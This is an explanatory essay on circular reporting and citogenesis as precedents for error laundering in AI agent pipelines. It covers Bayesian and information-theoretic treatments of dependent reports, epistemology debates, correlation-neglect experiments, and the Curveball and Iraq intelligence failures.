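# Circular reporting and citogenesis as precedents for error laundering by AI agents

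## Background: sources, relays and confirmation

Circular reporting occurs when a claim appears to come from several independent sources but comes from only one. It has misled newspapers, intelligence services, encyclopedias and scientists, often without anyone meaning to deceive. In 2026 several researchers described a similar failure among AI programs that pass work to one another, where an unverified statement can end up looking like a checked fact.

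Suppose a reader wants the founding date of a small town, Veramoor, and finds five web pages: an encyclopedia entry, a travel guide, a newspaper's anniversary supplement, a hotel's page on local history and a school project. All five give the year as 1204, so the reader takes the date as settled. But the encyclopedia's editor got the year from an internet forum post whose anonymous author said it was only a guess, and the other four writers got it, directly or indirectly, from the same post. Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026), in *LaunderBench*, invented the town and its date for a test of AI research agents. In their example, an agent reports the year as "widely documented across multiple sources".

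The forum post is the *root* of the claim, meaning the first observation, document or statement from which later reports of it descend. A root can be a medieval charter or, as here, a guess. The five pages are *relays*. A relay is a person, publication or agent that passes on a claim without establishing it. If the newspaper's reporter had found a charter in the county archive, the supplement would have had its own root. *Independent corroboration* is agreement between reports that have different roots and did not copy one another. The five reports about Veramoor share one root, so they provide no independent corroboration.

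*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) compares two groups of three analysts who all predict that a company will default on its debts. In the first group, one analyst examined the audited accounts, another examined payment records from the banks, and the third interviewed suppliers. The analysts in the second group give detailed and quite different arguments, but these all trace back to a single credit-rating report. A vote count is the same for both groups, but only the analysts in the first group corroborate one another. Differences in wording don't establish independence either, because people who share a source can argue differently and, as Bara notes, separate observations can produce nearly identical reports.

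*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026), a paper on models that work from an archive of records and summaries, gives a simple rule for counting roots. Each record lists its parents, the records it derives from. A record without parents is its own root, and any other record has exactly the roots of its parents. By this rule, the five pages about Veramoor have a single root, the forum post. The paper acknowledges that the rule depends on complete links. If the travel guide's author never mentions the encyclopedia, the guide looks like a root. Distinct roots can also share an error, as when two historians read different charters and make the same mistake converting dates from an old calendar.

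A reader also cannot identify a relay from its wording. "The archivist told me" may introduce a report from someone who has read the charter or from someone who has read the hotel's web page, and the reader cannot tell which without knowing how the archivist got the information. Jiao and colleagues make this point with the old distinction between testimony, a report from a source that directly established the fact, and hearsay, which has passed through at least one intermediary that did not.

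### Star, chain and loop

Some patterns of copying are much harder to spot than others. In a *star*, many reports copy one root. All five writers have read the forum post itself, and any references they give point to it. Comparing two of the pages is enough to expose the problem.

In a *chain*, each report copies the last. The encyclopedia's editor reads the post, the guide's author reads the encyclopedia, the newspaper's reporter reads the guide, and so on down to the school project. Every page cites a different source, and every citation is accurate, because the cited page does contain the year 1204. A reader who checks only one step back is therefore reassured. Only a reader who follows the references all the way back finds the guess, and the wording may have changed along the chain from "probably around 1204, at a guess" to "founded in 1204". Two chains can also start from the same post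 but share no other page, a mixed pattern that Jiao and colleagues call fake corroboration.

A *loop* forms when a claim returns to its origin as confirmation. For example, the forum's guesser might find the newspaper supplement a year later and add "confirmed, see the newspaper" to the old post. The root now cites a source more respectable than itself. The references form a circle, and only the publication dates show which source came first. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop of this kind between people and a language model. The model repeats a claim, someone quotes or summarizes the answer, and that text goes back into the material the model works from, where it can be mistaken for a further observation.

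Circular reporting covers all of these patterns, whether or not they form a circle, because the definition requires only that several apparent sources trace back to one. It therefore includes American assessments of Iraq's biological weapons before the 2003 war, which relied heavily on a single informant code-named Curveball. *Citogenesis* is a narrower case in which a publication repeats an unsourced statement from Wikipedia, and Wikipedia's editors then cite that publication as the source. The word comes from xkcd's *Citogenesis*, a web comic that Randall Munroe published in 2011. In the comic, someone types an invented fact into Wikipedia and a rushed writer copies it into an article. An editor then cites the article, and other writers repeat the fact because it now has "a real source". A flow chart in the last panel has a separate path for "slightly more careful writers", which feeds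 more citations back into Wikipedia. Once the loop has closed, checking that a statement has a reference no longer helps writers catch the error.

### From a language model to a pipeline of agents

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a very large body of text which words tend to follow which, and that writes by continuing the text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an *AI agent* as an AI that can plan towards goals, adapt as it works through multi-step tasks, and interact with its environment with little or no human oversight. Its examples of interaction are creating files, taking actions on the web and delegating tasks to other agents.

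In an *agent pipeline*, several AI agents share the work on one task, each using what others have written. A *handoff* is the point where one agent's output becomes another agent's input. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a typical pipeline for financial reports, with a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer working in sequence. The work is divided much as it would be in a small publishing office.

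Suppose someone asks a pipeline of this design for a short history of Veramoor. The researcher agent searches the web and notes "founded 1204". The analyst agent calculates that the town is 822 years old in 2026 and 46 years older than a neighbour with a charter of 1250. The writer agent then produces a paragraph describing Veramoor as the senior town of the valley. The reviewer agent checks whether the figures agree with one another and approves the text, because the suspect figures all derive from the same number and are therefore consistent. The guess has now led to claims about the town's age and rank that appear nowhere in the forum post, so a search for the post's original wording would no longer find them.

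In the pipelines that Singh and Pawar describe, an agent receives only the text its predecessor wrote, with no record of where a claim came from, no measure of confidence and no access to the source documents. Their reviewer agent could therefore check only whether the text was internally consistent, whereas a human reviewer could at least ask the researcher where 1204 came from. Designers can give agents search tools or pass the source documents along, but text-only handoffs are common because plain text is the easiest thing to pass.

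Job titles can also make agents seem more independent than they are. Singh and Pawar measured how detectable errors remain from stage to stage in a pipeline of four agents, all running on gpt-4o-mini with different instructions. Four people in those roles would have different habits and blind spots, but copies of one model may well have the same ones.

Pipelines need not be linear, and every pattern from the web can recur inside one. Bara notes that the coordinating program can send one document to several agents, forming a star, or feed one agent's output to the next, forming a chain. A summary or translation of a document can also return to the system later in a form that looks unrelated. In these cases the system itself creates the dependence that it then counts as corroboration, whereas a newspaper that copies a rival did not commission the rival's story. Bara grants that earlier research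 on networks that exchange estimates had already shown this effect. Agents mainly change its scale and cost. A system can produce thirty differently worded reports on one document in a few minutes, for next to nothing.

### What error laundering is

*Error laundering* happens when an unverified or false claim gains credibility by passing through relays that hide its origin or its weakness. The term comes from money laundering, in which money moves through ordinary businesses until nobody can see where it came from, but error laundering requires no intent. In circular reporting, a claim with one source appears to have several. The Veramoor history shows that a single document can also have false support, from an approval that looks like a check on the facts.

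Passing a claim along does not always launder it. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) tracked individual claims from one agent to the next and found that corrections and weakenings made up 54.6% of all transitions. Some of the apparent improvement was actually loss, because agents also deleted claims and corrupted some that had been factual. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that every handoff must make things worse. It is also consistent with the definition of a relay, since an agent that goes back to the evidence and establishes the fact is no longer a relay.

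*Hallucination*, a language model's production of statements that nothing supports, is one way for an error to start. Laundering happens to a claim afterwards, and the claim may have started with a person, as the Veramoor date did. A hallucination that the next reader catches is never laundered. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) makes a similar distinction when it treats false consensus among agents as a problem of propagation as well as generation. People easily confuse hallucination with laundering, and the difference matters for remedies because a model that never invented anything could still find five pages repeating a guess and report it as common knowledge.

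No one in the Veramoor case lied, since a lie requires someone to assert what they believe to be false. The forum author admitted to guessing the year, and the people who copied it did so in good faith. Deliberate disinformation is different, though it could spread by the same route if a propagandist posted the date on purpose and left the same careless writers to repeat it. But measures against intruders, such as checking that each message really comes from the agent it names, would have stopped nothing in the Veramoor case. Singh and Pawar stress that well-intentioned agents following their instructions are enough to produce the failure they measured.

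Model collapse is the degradation of models trained repeatedly on text that older models wrote. Rare features of the original human text can drop out, and the models' output becomes narrower and less accurate. This changes the models themselves and takes new rounds of training, whereas laundering can happen within minutes among unchanged models. The two may interact, since a history of Veramoor that agents publish today could end up in the training text of a later model.

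The word "error" can also mislead, because a laundered claim may be true. If an archivist found a charter tomorrow showing that Veramoor dates from 1204, all five pages would turn out to be right, but they would still have been worthless as confirmation before the discovery. Laundering misrepresents how well a claim is supported, which affects how researchers can test for it. Jiao and colleagues use fictional places and things, so that no model can know the answer beforehand, and they score how firmly an agent's answer presents the claim. An agent that gives the year and adds that it traces back to one anonymous guess has not laundered the claim.

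### The human defences

People developed defences against this failure long before AI agents existed. One is the *source label*, a statement attached to a claim that gives its origin and how far it can be trusted. For Veramoor, the label "Forum post, author guessing" would have been enough if every writer had copied it along with the year. *Vetting* means checking whether a source is reliable and had the access it claims, which here would mean asking whether the forum post's author had ever seen the town's records. Editors and intelligence analysts also look for a second source whose information has a separate origin. If a claim has already spread, they can issue a *recall*, a notice to users that a distributed report has been withdrawn and should no longer be relied on.

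These defences may not all work when the relays are AI agents, because they developed among people and rely on things people do without instruction. A reporter usually remembers who told her something and can call them back, whereas the last agent in a text-only pipeline has only the words it received. But software can log every handoff in full, which no newsroom or intelligence service has managed, and attaching a label takes almost no effort. Defences that people apply badly because they are tedious might therefore suit agents well, while those that depend on someone sensing that a story is too neat might not work at all.

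## When agreement adds evidence and when it only repeats

The five pages about Veramoor add no evidence to the forum post they derive from. If they had independent sources, we could calculate how much they would add, most simply for a yes-or-no question such as whether Veramoor is older than its neighbour with the charter of 1250. In this example, the reader starts with no leaning either way, and each report is right 70% of the time, whichever answer is true.

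One report that Veramoor is older raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.70. The odds go from 1:1 to 7:3 because such a report is 7/3 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. A second report with its own root multiplies the odds by 7/3 again, which gives 49:9, or a probability of 0.845. A third raises it to 0.927 and a fifth to 0.986. An exact copy of the first report gives the same answer whether that answer is true or false, so it multiplies the odds by one, and the probability stays at 0.70 however many copies arrive. A reader who mistakes five copies for five independent reports will put the probability at 0.986 when it should be 0.70.

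Copies can also make the weaker side of a dispute look stronger. If three independent reports favour Veramoor and fifty copies of one report favour the neighbour, the fifty copies count as one report. That report cancels one of the three, which leaves a probability of 0.845 that Veramoor is older.

Multiplying the odds is correct only if, once the truth is fixed, a mistake in one report makes a mistake in another no more or less likely. The reports will still tend to agree because they both depend on the truth. Barnett points out in *Belief Dependence* that two people who are each right five times out of six must reach the same conclusion at least two-thirds of the time, even if they have never met. Frequent agreement is therefore weak evidence of copying.

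Bara gives a general definition of a report that adds nothing. Let Θ be the unknown fact, R the reports a reader already has, and Z a new report. Z adds nothing when

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0.

The expression on the left is the conditional mutual information, the average amount by which Z would reduce uncertainty about Θ for someone who already has R. Bara calls a report that meets the condition an epistemic Sybil, after the Sybil attack in computer security, in which one participant poses as many. The definition depends on what the reader already has, not on wording, authorship or intent. The school project adds nothing for someone who has read the hotel's page it copied, but quite a lot for someone who hasn't.

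If a set of reports Y derives entirely from a root source E, the reports together cannot contain more information about an unknown Θ than E does. This standard result is called the data-processing inequality and is written I(Θ; Y) ≤ I(Θ; E). For example, thirty summaries of a credit-rating report cannot contain more information about whether the company will default than the report itself does. Together they may still contain more than any single summary, because one may keep a detail that another drops.

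Even a language model told only to paraphrase a document might correct it using something it learned in training, and the paraphrase would then draw on a second source. Bara used fictional companies in the experiments partly to rule this out.

### Several readings of one document

If several clerks read the same damaged charter, each may misread it, and the charter itself may be wrong. Averaging their readings reduces the clerks' errors but does not correct any error in the charter.

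In Bara's model, the root's error has variance σ² and each reader's own error has variance ν². The average of m readings then has an error variance of σ² + ν²/m, which can never fall below σ². Let r be the correlation between the errors of two reports. If the readers err independently, r equals σ²/(σ² + ν²), the share of a report's error variance that comes from the root. Comparing the variance of the average with that of a single report shows that m readings are worth

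m / (1 + r(m − 1))

independent reports. With r = 0.5, ten reports are worth about 1.8, and no number of them is worth more than 2.

| Correlation r | Worth of 2 reports | Worth of 10 reports | Worth of 100 reports | Upper limit (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

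The formula comes from survey sampling, where ten members of one household give a pollster less information than ten people from ten households. It is exact only for numerical estimates with normally distributed errors of equal size and equal correlation. For prose reports it is at best a rough guide, but it does show that when errors are modestly correlated, additional reports soon add little evidence.

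Bara tested the model with more than 20,000 calls to a small language model, which read short memos about the quarterly revenue of fictional companies. Each memo gave the revenue of one business segment directly, a second as a percentage of the first, and a third as growth over an earlier figure, so the language model had to work out the total. The memos were inaccurate by a controlled amount. A program then combined the estimates and calculated an interval that should contain the company's true revenue 95% of the time.

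When the program treated all estimates as independent, its intervals became far too narrow. The interval contained the true revenue for 94.0% of 300 companies with one reading of one memo, but for only 26.3% with 32 readings of the same memo. The extra readings narrowed the interval as much as 32 separate memos would have, but they made the combined estimate only slightly more accurate.

To check that the shared memo was to blame, Bara kept the number of readings at 16 and varied the number of memos. The intervals contained the truth 40.0% of the time with a single memo and 92.7% of the time with 16 memos, one per reading. The second figure matched the rate for a method that was given the memo behind each estimate, so having 16 readings did no harm when each was based on a different memo.

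With up to 32 readings of one memo, coverage still fell as low as 85.0% under the method that took account of ancestry, because it assumed that errors in different readings were independent. The model tended to repeat its own misreadings, and the correlation between its reading errors was 0.719. A method that allowed for this correlation kept coverage between 94.0% and 95.3%. Bara tried this correction only after seeing the simpler method fail, but estimated the correlation from a separate set of companies, which makes the result more convincing. Putting the measured values into the formula raises r from 0.33 to about 0.81, so 32 readings provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent reports.

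The 0.719 should not be applied to other systems, because it comes from one small model, whose arithmetic was unreliable, and one type of synthetic memo. Bara also took every reading straight from the memo, in the star pattern, and did not test a chain.

### Relays that could have said no

A newspaper editor might print a charter's date without having seen the charter, but would have rejected a date that seemed doubtful. This is more than copying, though it isn't a second reading of the document. Philosophers disagree about how much evidence this kind of agreement adds.

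Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether a layperson faced with disagreeing experts should side with the larger group. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Once the first person's opinion is known, a second person's agreement supports a claim only if that agreement was more likely with the claim true than with the claim false.
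2. A blind follower agrees with the guru in either case.
3. Someone who already knows the guru's opinion therefore learns nothing about the claim from the follower's.
4. A layperson cannot take for granted that the experts on the larger side are not following one another, or some third party.

So a group's larger size is not, by itself, a reason to side with it. A follower's agreement multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the probability of agreeing if it is true, divided by the probability of agreeing if it is false. For a blind follower, that ratio is 1/1, so the odds don't change. They also don't change if the follower adopts only 80% of the guru's opinions, true and false alike, because 0.8/0.8 is still one.

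One reply to step 4 is to presume independence until there is evidence against it. Goldman thinks this is too generous, because people in the same field have very often learned from the same few experts, even if they have never influenced each other.

But Goldman allows that second-hand agreement can count as evidence. If someone hears a claim, examines the reasons for it and could have rejected it, step 2 fails and the agreement counts. In Barnett's example, a student, Chad, copies Beth's answer in a logic exam but has a 50% chance of catching any mistake in it. If Beth is 70% accurate, like the earlier reports, and Chad never rejects a correct answer, he is twice as likely to agree when the answer is right as when it is wrong. His agreement therefore raises the odds that the answer is right from 7:3 to 14:3, a probability of 0.82. That is almost as high as the 0.845 from a second independent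 report, although Chad has not solved the problem himself.

If Chad goes over every answer and never changes one, his agreement adds no evidence, however long he spends on it. The reviewer agent's approval in the Veramoor pipeline also added no evidence, because its consistency check would have passed any founding date.

*When experts disagree* (Coady, 2007) rejects the principle behind step 3. *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas* (Alves and Posselt) explains the objection with weather forecasts. People who repeat a forecaster's prediction without question may know nothing about the weather and still be good at telling which forecasters to trust. Hearing that they follow a particular forecaster gives a listener more reason to trust that forecaster, and hence the forecast.

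The effect can be large. Suppose the listener thinks the forecaster is equally likely to be an expert, who is right 90% of the time, or a bluffer, who is right 50% of the time. The listener should then give the forecast a probability of 0.70. Suppose also that a follower would repeat an expert's forecast with probability 0.8 and a bluffer's with probability 0.2. If the follower repeats the forecast, the listener should raise the probability that the forecaster is an expert from 0.5 to 0.8, and the probability that the forecast is right from 0.70 to 0.82.

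This is only an apparent counterexample to Goldman, because I(Θ; Z | R) is not zero here, for the reason given in his own first step. A false forecast is more likely to have come from a bluffer, whom the follower would probably have ignored. For the listener, the probability that the follower agrees is about 0.59 if the forecast is true and 0.30 if it is false, so step 2 does not apply. Coady is right that a person can repeat a claim without examining it and still add evidence, and Goldman's test allows for that once the calculation includes the listener's uncertainty about the forecaster. Barnett adds that the evidence in such cases comes from the follower's vetting of the forecaster. A listener who already knew that the follower had vetted and approved the forecaster would learn nothing more from hearing the forecast repeated.

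Jennifer Lackey's 2013 objection is more radical. As Barnett presents it, she distinguishes people who parrot a source from people who rely on it while assessing its reliability and watching for reasons to doubt it. She argues that the second group adds support even when its members depend completely on the source. People who parrot the source add none, but she attributes this to their irrationality. She sees no need for a principle that dependent opinions between equals add no support, because someone who would repeat anything is no longer the intellectual equal of the person they copy.

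Barnett replies with a deliberately unrealistic case in which millions of people judge a chicken's sex by its strut. The method is right 90% of the time, and nobody can misapply it. They all have good evidence that it works, and none of them copies anyone. Yet when they all declare a chicken male, the probability that it is male is 0.9, the same as if only one of them had spoken. No one is irrational, so irrationality cannot explain why the extra opinions add no evidence. I think the case refutes Lackey's stronger conclusion but not her point about critical relays.

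Barnett's test is whether someone who knew the first opinion could have predicted the second with certainty. If so, the second adds no evidence, whether the cause is copying or a shared method. Copies of one model reading the same memo come close to meeting this condition.

An opinion can be unpredictable, however, and still add nothing. In another of Barnett's cases, Chad rolls a die, copies Beth's answer on anything but a six, and writes down the opposite on a six. He is right more often than not and nobody can predict his answer, but someone who has seen Beth's paper learns from it only whether he rolled a six. Random variation between two runs of a language model is no more informative. A reliable opinion can also add nothing. A student who adopts the majority answer of three friends may well be more reliable than any of them, but her answer is no help to someone who has heard all three.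 Likewise, an agent that only summarizes other agents' findings adds no evidence for someone who already has those findings.

Coady also defends rumours by arguing that people tend not to repeat stories they find implausible, so a rumour that has travelled far has survived many small tests. Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's *What to Believe Now*, objects that people find plausible whatever fits their existing beliefs. The blood libel, the accusation that Jews murdered Christians for ritual purposes, spread in medieval Europe because it fitted the beliefs of antisemitic populations, so its spread was no evidence that it was true. But Alexandra also cites research on workplace rumours, which tend to be accurate and to become more so as they circulate. Colleagues have a stake in the truth, some of them know relevant facts, and they know who among them is unreliable. People who share a prejudice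 lack these advantages and may pass on a false story more readily than a true one.

### What the reports alone cannot reveal

All these calculations assume that the reader knows who copied whom. Bara proves that the reader cannot always learn this from the reports alone. The proof compares a case where the second report is an exact copy of the first with a case where it has its own root. In both cases, each report is right 70% of the time, and the reader sees two reports that say yes.

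The correct probability is 0.700 in the first situation and 0.845 in the second. A rule that uses only the reports has the same input in both, so it must give the same answer and be wrong in at least one. The best compromise is the midpoint, about 0.772, which is off by about 0.072 either way. Choosing the answer at random does not help, because the average error in at least one situation is still that large. Knowing the sources' accuracy more precisely does not help either, because the proof already assumes the rule uses the exact figure of 70%.

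The theorem rules out a guarantee of being right in both situations, but a reader who knows how common copying is can still make a sensible guess. If copying and independence are equally likely beforehand, the probability that two matching reports are correct is about 0.75. This is closer to the figure for copies than to the figure for independent reports, because copies always match, whereas independent reports with 70% accuracy match only 58% of the time. However, the reader can't work out the rate of copying from the two reports alone.

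Similar wording can be a poor guide to whether reports share a source. Bara tested a filter that groups reports with similar explanations and counts each group once. For each of 200 fictional companies, the filter received four reports based on either one memo or four. A program had replaced the model's explanations with similar or dissimilar stock text and left the estimates unchanged. Switching between similar and dissimilar text changed the average number of groups by 1.425, while going from one memo to four changed it by 0.040, which is indistinguishable from zero. Making the filter stricter or more lenient did not solve the problem, because at every setting it either merged at least 84.6% of the similar-sounding pairs that came from different memos or separated at least 84.6% of the different-sounding pairs that came from the same memo.

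The test was harsh because the stock text carried no trace of the memo behind it, which left the filter almost nothing to work with. Ordinary explanations may contain more clues, such as a distinctive error that appears in two reports. Bara presents the result as a stress test and does not estimate how often such a filter would fail in normal use. Still, a filter that rewording can defeat is a poor safeguard against language models.

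### Whether people discount shared sources

People may know how a set of reports is derived and still not use that knowledge. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) asked subjects to estimate hidden numbers from signals that four computers had drawn. One group received the four signals separately. The other received computer A's signal and three averages, each of A's signal and one other computer's.

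The second group could recover the missing signals by doubling each average and subtracting A's number. Subjects who averaged the four messages gave computer A a weight of 62.5% instead of 25%. In one round of a slightly modified version, the signals were 810, −822, −99 and 409, with a mean of 74.5. Averaging the four messages gives about 442. The median answer was 75 among subjects who saw the separate signals and 208.5 among those who saw the averages.

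Enke and Zimmermann scored each subject on a scale where 0 means fully correcting for the overlap and 1 means ignoring it. In the main experiment, with 47 people in each group and ten estimates per person, the median was 0.68 for those who received the averages and 0.05 for those who received separate signals. Tripling the stakes barely changed the medians (0.65 and 0.02), and subjects did not improve over the ten rounds. Individual subjects differed, however, and a statistical model that sorted them into two types put about 17% close to the correct answer and the other 83% at an average score of 0.79.

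The subjects knew how the messages had been produced, which was the information they needed, but most failed to apply it. Enke and Zimmermann attribute much of the error to complexity, because people are less likely to notice double-counting when they have more signals and messages to deal with. In a simpler version of the task, again with 47 people per group, the median score for overlapping messages fell to 0.00, meaning that the typical subject corrected for the overlap completely. Individual scores still varied widely, so some people made errors even in the simpler version.

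## Curveball and the Niger uranium documents

Unlike Enke and Zimmermann's subjects, who knew exactly how their messages overlapped, most officials who read American intelligence on Iraq in 2002 did not know how the reports overlapped. In October of that year, the American agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment, which stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. After the invasion of March 2003, the CIA-led Iraq Survey Group found no stocks of biological weapons and no trace of the mobile factories that the estimate described.

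President George W. Bush appointed a commission to find out what had gone wrong with the intelligence on weapons of mass destruction (WMD). *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), traces the claim about biological weapons largely to one informant and a claim about uranium to forged documents.

### From Munich to Washington

In November 1999 an Iraqi chemical engineer landed in Munich and asked for asylum. He later told German intelligence officers that he had helped build factories on trucks where Iraq could make biological weapons out of sight of United Nations inspectors. The officers questioned him from January 2000 to September 2001 and shared the results with the American military, which gave him the code name Curveball.

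The Commission did not name the foreign service. *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*, published in the Los Angeles Times in 2005, identified it as Germany's BND and described how Curveball's information reached US agencies. BND officers usually questioned him in Arabic through a translator, with some English and later some German, and wrote summaries in German. A team from the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) translated these into English and summarized them again. The DIA's Defense HUMINT Service, which gathers intelligence from human sources, then sent the results to other agencies. At the CIA they went to WINPAC, the centre that analyses foreign weapons programmes, and CIA artists turned Curveball's rough sketches into detailed drawings of the trucks.

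Some details seem to have changed as Curveball's account was passed on. British intelligence, which received its own summaries from the BND, assumed that the trucks could make agents fit for weapons. Curveball had described only a liquid slurry that was no use in a bomb or warhead, and Lord Butler, who led the British inquiry into prewar intelligence, blamed the BND's incomplete reporting. Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council in February 2003 that an eyewitness had been at the site when 12 technicians died in a 1998 accident, and the Commission also understood Curveball to have claimed that he was present. German officers told the newspaper that he had only heard rumours. If they were right, a rumour had become an eyewitness account by the time Powell spoke. By 2005, however, the Germans had their own reputation to protect, and Prados (2007) reports in *The Record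 on Curveball* that the BND had refused to show the CIA the original transcripts, which might have settled the point.

Nobody in this reporting chain established that Curveball had worked where he said he had. The BND would not let Americans question him, saying that he spoke no English and disliked Americans. Defense HUMINT only passed on his reports, and one of its officials told the Commission that it was merely a "conduit". In its view, vetting was the analysts' job, and their finding the information credible validated the source. But analysts in Washington were in no position to vet him, because they can judge only whether a story is consistent, technically possible and in keeping with the access the source claims. Officers in the field have to check whether a source really had that access by looking into his background and motives, which the CIA's Directorate of Operations routinely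 tries to do even for sources it cannot meet.

### Ninety-five reports and three more

Defense HUMINT distributed 95 reports from Curveball. By the October 2002 estimate, three other people had each contributed one report on mobile facilities, and analysts took these as corroboration.

One was another asylum seeker, who said in June 2001 that Iraq had transportable facilities for biological weapons. He contradicted this in October 2003, but the DIA never recalled or corrected the earlier report. Another had ties to the Iraqi National Congress (INC), an exile group opposed to Saddam Hussein, and American officials had already judged him a fabricator. The third described fermentation units on trucks and railway cars. The CIA later discovered that he was not the direct source of this information, and the foreign service that had supplied it would not say who was. The Los Angeles Times calls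 all three men frauds, but the Commission does not go that far about the third.

Curveball's 95 reports all came from one man, but they differ somewhat from 95 copies of one report. Each added details that someone could check, and a liar who talks for twenty months has many chances to make a mistake. When analysts checked some of the details, contractors found that the design he described worked, and satellite images showed buildings where he had placed them. But an engineer can describe a workable machine that nobody has built, and the images showed at most that he knew the places.

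One check did contradict his story. In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that satellite images of the site showed a wall across the path the trucks supposedly took. Analysts replied that Iraq was good at deception and that the wall might be a temporary structure meant to fool satellites. By Goldman's test, the analysts' acceptance of the story was no evidence for it if they would have accepted it with or without the wall. UN inspectors visited the site days after Powell's speech and found that the wall was permanent.

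Some of the apparent confirmation of Curveball's story may have come from the same sources he used. At a heated meeting in December 2002, a WINPAC analyst defended him against the CIA officer who ran operations in the region. According to a participant quoted by the Los Angeles Times, the analyst had confirmed many of his details on the internet, and the officer replied, "That's where he got it too." CIA officials later concluded that Curveball had combined facts, internet research and office gossip. The idea of mobile germ factories predated his account. A UN inspector had suggested it in 1992, and in 1994 inspectors acting on a tip stopped ice-cream trucks in Baghdad and found only ice cream. Analysts trusted Curveball partly because his account fitted their suspicions, but those suspicions may have helped shape what he told them.

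### How "cannot confirm" became "has"

The wording grew firmer over two years, as these phrases quoted in *Case Study* show.

| Date | Document or speaker | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | Special Intelligence Report | "credible reporting from a single source suggests" production, but "we cannot confirm" it |
| October 2001 | WINPAC assessment | "judged" that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents |
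| July 2002 | CIA paper for senior officials | Iraq "has transportable production facilities", "according to defectors" |
| September 2002 | CIA director George Tenet, to Senate committees | "we know Iraq has developed a redundant capability" |
| October 2002 | National Intelligence Estimate | Iraq "has" biological weapons, with "high confidence" |

Curveball had stopped supplying reports by September 2001, so he gave the agencies nothing new between the second row and the last. They had other reasons for concern, including factories with both civilian and military uses and old stockpiles that Iraq had never fully accounted for, but the Commission found that the mobile units were instrumental in raising the assessment. Analysts calculated some of the alarming figures themselves. According to the Los Angeles Times, they worked out how much seven mobile laboratories could make by running nonstop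 for six months, although Curveball claimed to have seen only one.

The first document in the table had a good source label: "a single source". The estimate attributed its judgment on mobile facilities to "multiple sensitive sources", which was literally true but did not show that one man had supplied about a hundred reports and the others one each.

The estimate also called Curveball "credible". The word apparently meant that what he described was technically plausible, but a lay reader would naturally take it to mean that he was trustworthy. Such a reader would not have guessed that no American had been able to question him or that the BND had trouble controlling him.

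Some people inside the CIA also overestimated how much evidence there was. In September or early October 2002, Tyler Drumheller, who ran the agency's operations in Europe, had lunch with a BND representative. By Drumheller's account, the representative told him that Curveball had suffered a breakdown and was probably a fabricator. Drumheller passed this on but thought it "no big deal", because he assumed that the agencies had other reporting and, as he told the Commission, could not imagine that Curveball was "it".

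German officers, like the Americans, knew that their own evidence was weak and assumed that the other side's was better. They told the Los Angeles Times that their American colleagues had repeatedly assured them that there were "three or four sources". The BND supervisor who watched Powell's speech on television thought the Americans must have "tons of stuff" from satellites and special forces.

### Who heard the warnings

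Drumheller and his staff say they tried to stop the use of Curveball's story. Before the December meeting, his group chief, Margaret Henoch, emailed colleagues that Curveball had been "embellishing, a bit" and that nobody had managed to vet him. The next day, an assistant to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, drafted a summary that listed five reasons to believe Curveball. It gave the doubts much less space, although it mentioned that the BND "may now be downgrading" its own view of him.

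What happened next is disputed. Drumheller says he told McLaughlin in late January 2003 that Curveball might be a fabricator, and that McLaughlin answered, "Oh my! I hope that's not true." He also says he raised the problem with Tenet by phone around midnight before Powell's speech, and that Tenet replied "yeah, yeah" and said he was exhausted.

McLaughlin told the Commission that he remembered no such meeting and would never have let the material through if he had known. His calendar shows a meeting with Drumheller on 28 January, but McLaughlin says, and one document from the time indicates, that it was about another subject. He did recall asking the WINPAC analyst about Curveball and receiving strong assurances. Tenet agrees that he telephoned, but says it was only to ask for a number. Prados quotes McLaughlin's public statement of April 2005 that he was "at a loss to understand" why officers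 with doubts had passed up so many chances to speak. Prados also reports, from Tenet's memoir, that the BND representative later denied having called Curveball a fabricator and said he had warned only that Curveball was a single source whose information nobody could verify.

Two colleagues partly support Drumheller's account, because they remember him describing the conversation with McLaughlin soon afterward. *Case Study* concludes that McLaughlin heard of the doubts in some form, though perhaps not in full, and it contains no evidence that anyone passed them to Powell. The Commission also noticed that the criticism became milder when officers wrote it down and as it moved up the hierarchy. This softening is plausible whichever man remembers the conversation correctly. A claim can gain credibility even when its wording stays the same, if the objections to it are weakened or lost as it is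 passed on.

### A warning without a recall

The case of the INC source is less open to dispute because the DIA had warned other agencies about him in writing. INC representatives in Washington brought him to the DIA, and in February 2002 he told Defense HUMINT that Iraq had decided in 1996 to set up mobile laboratories. The CIA's Directorate of Operations and a foreign service soon concluded that he was making things up. On their advice, Defense HUMINT issued a fabrication notice in May 2002, telling other agencies that he was unreliable.

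It did not recall his report, however, or attach the notice to it electronically. An analyst who found the report had to remember the notice and recognize that it referred to this source, which was not always obvious from the text. By July 2002 analysts were using his information again, and it went into the October estimate, some of the president's daily briefs and Powell's speech.

For his claim, the drafters' source notes for the estimate cited a May 2002 *Vanity Fair* article that quoted him as an unnamed defector. Anyone who checked the reference would have found nothing linking the article to the notice that the DIA had issued the same month.

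Defense HUMINT had one more chance to catch the error. On 2 and 3 February 2003, one of its division chiefs attended the meetings where officials checked Powell's speech. He knew about the fabrication notice but said he had not realized that the passage came from the source it concerned. Powell later complained to the Los Angeles Times that people at his briefings had known about the warning. They may have known about it without realizing that it applied to the speech.

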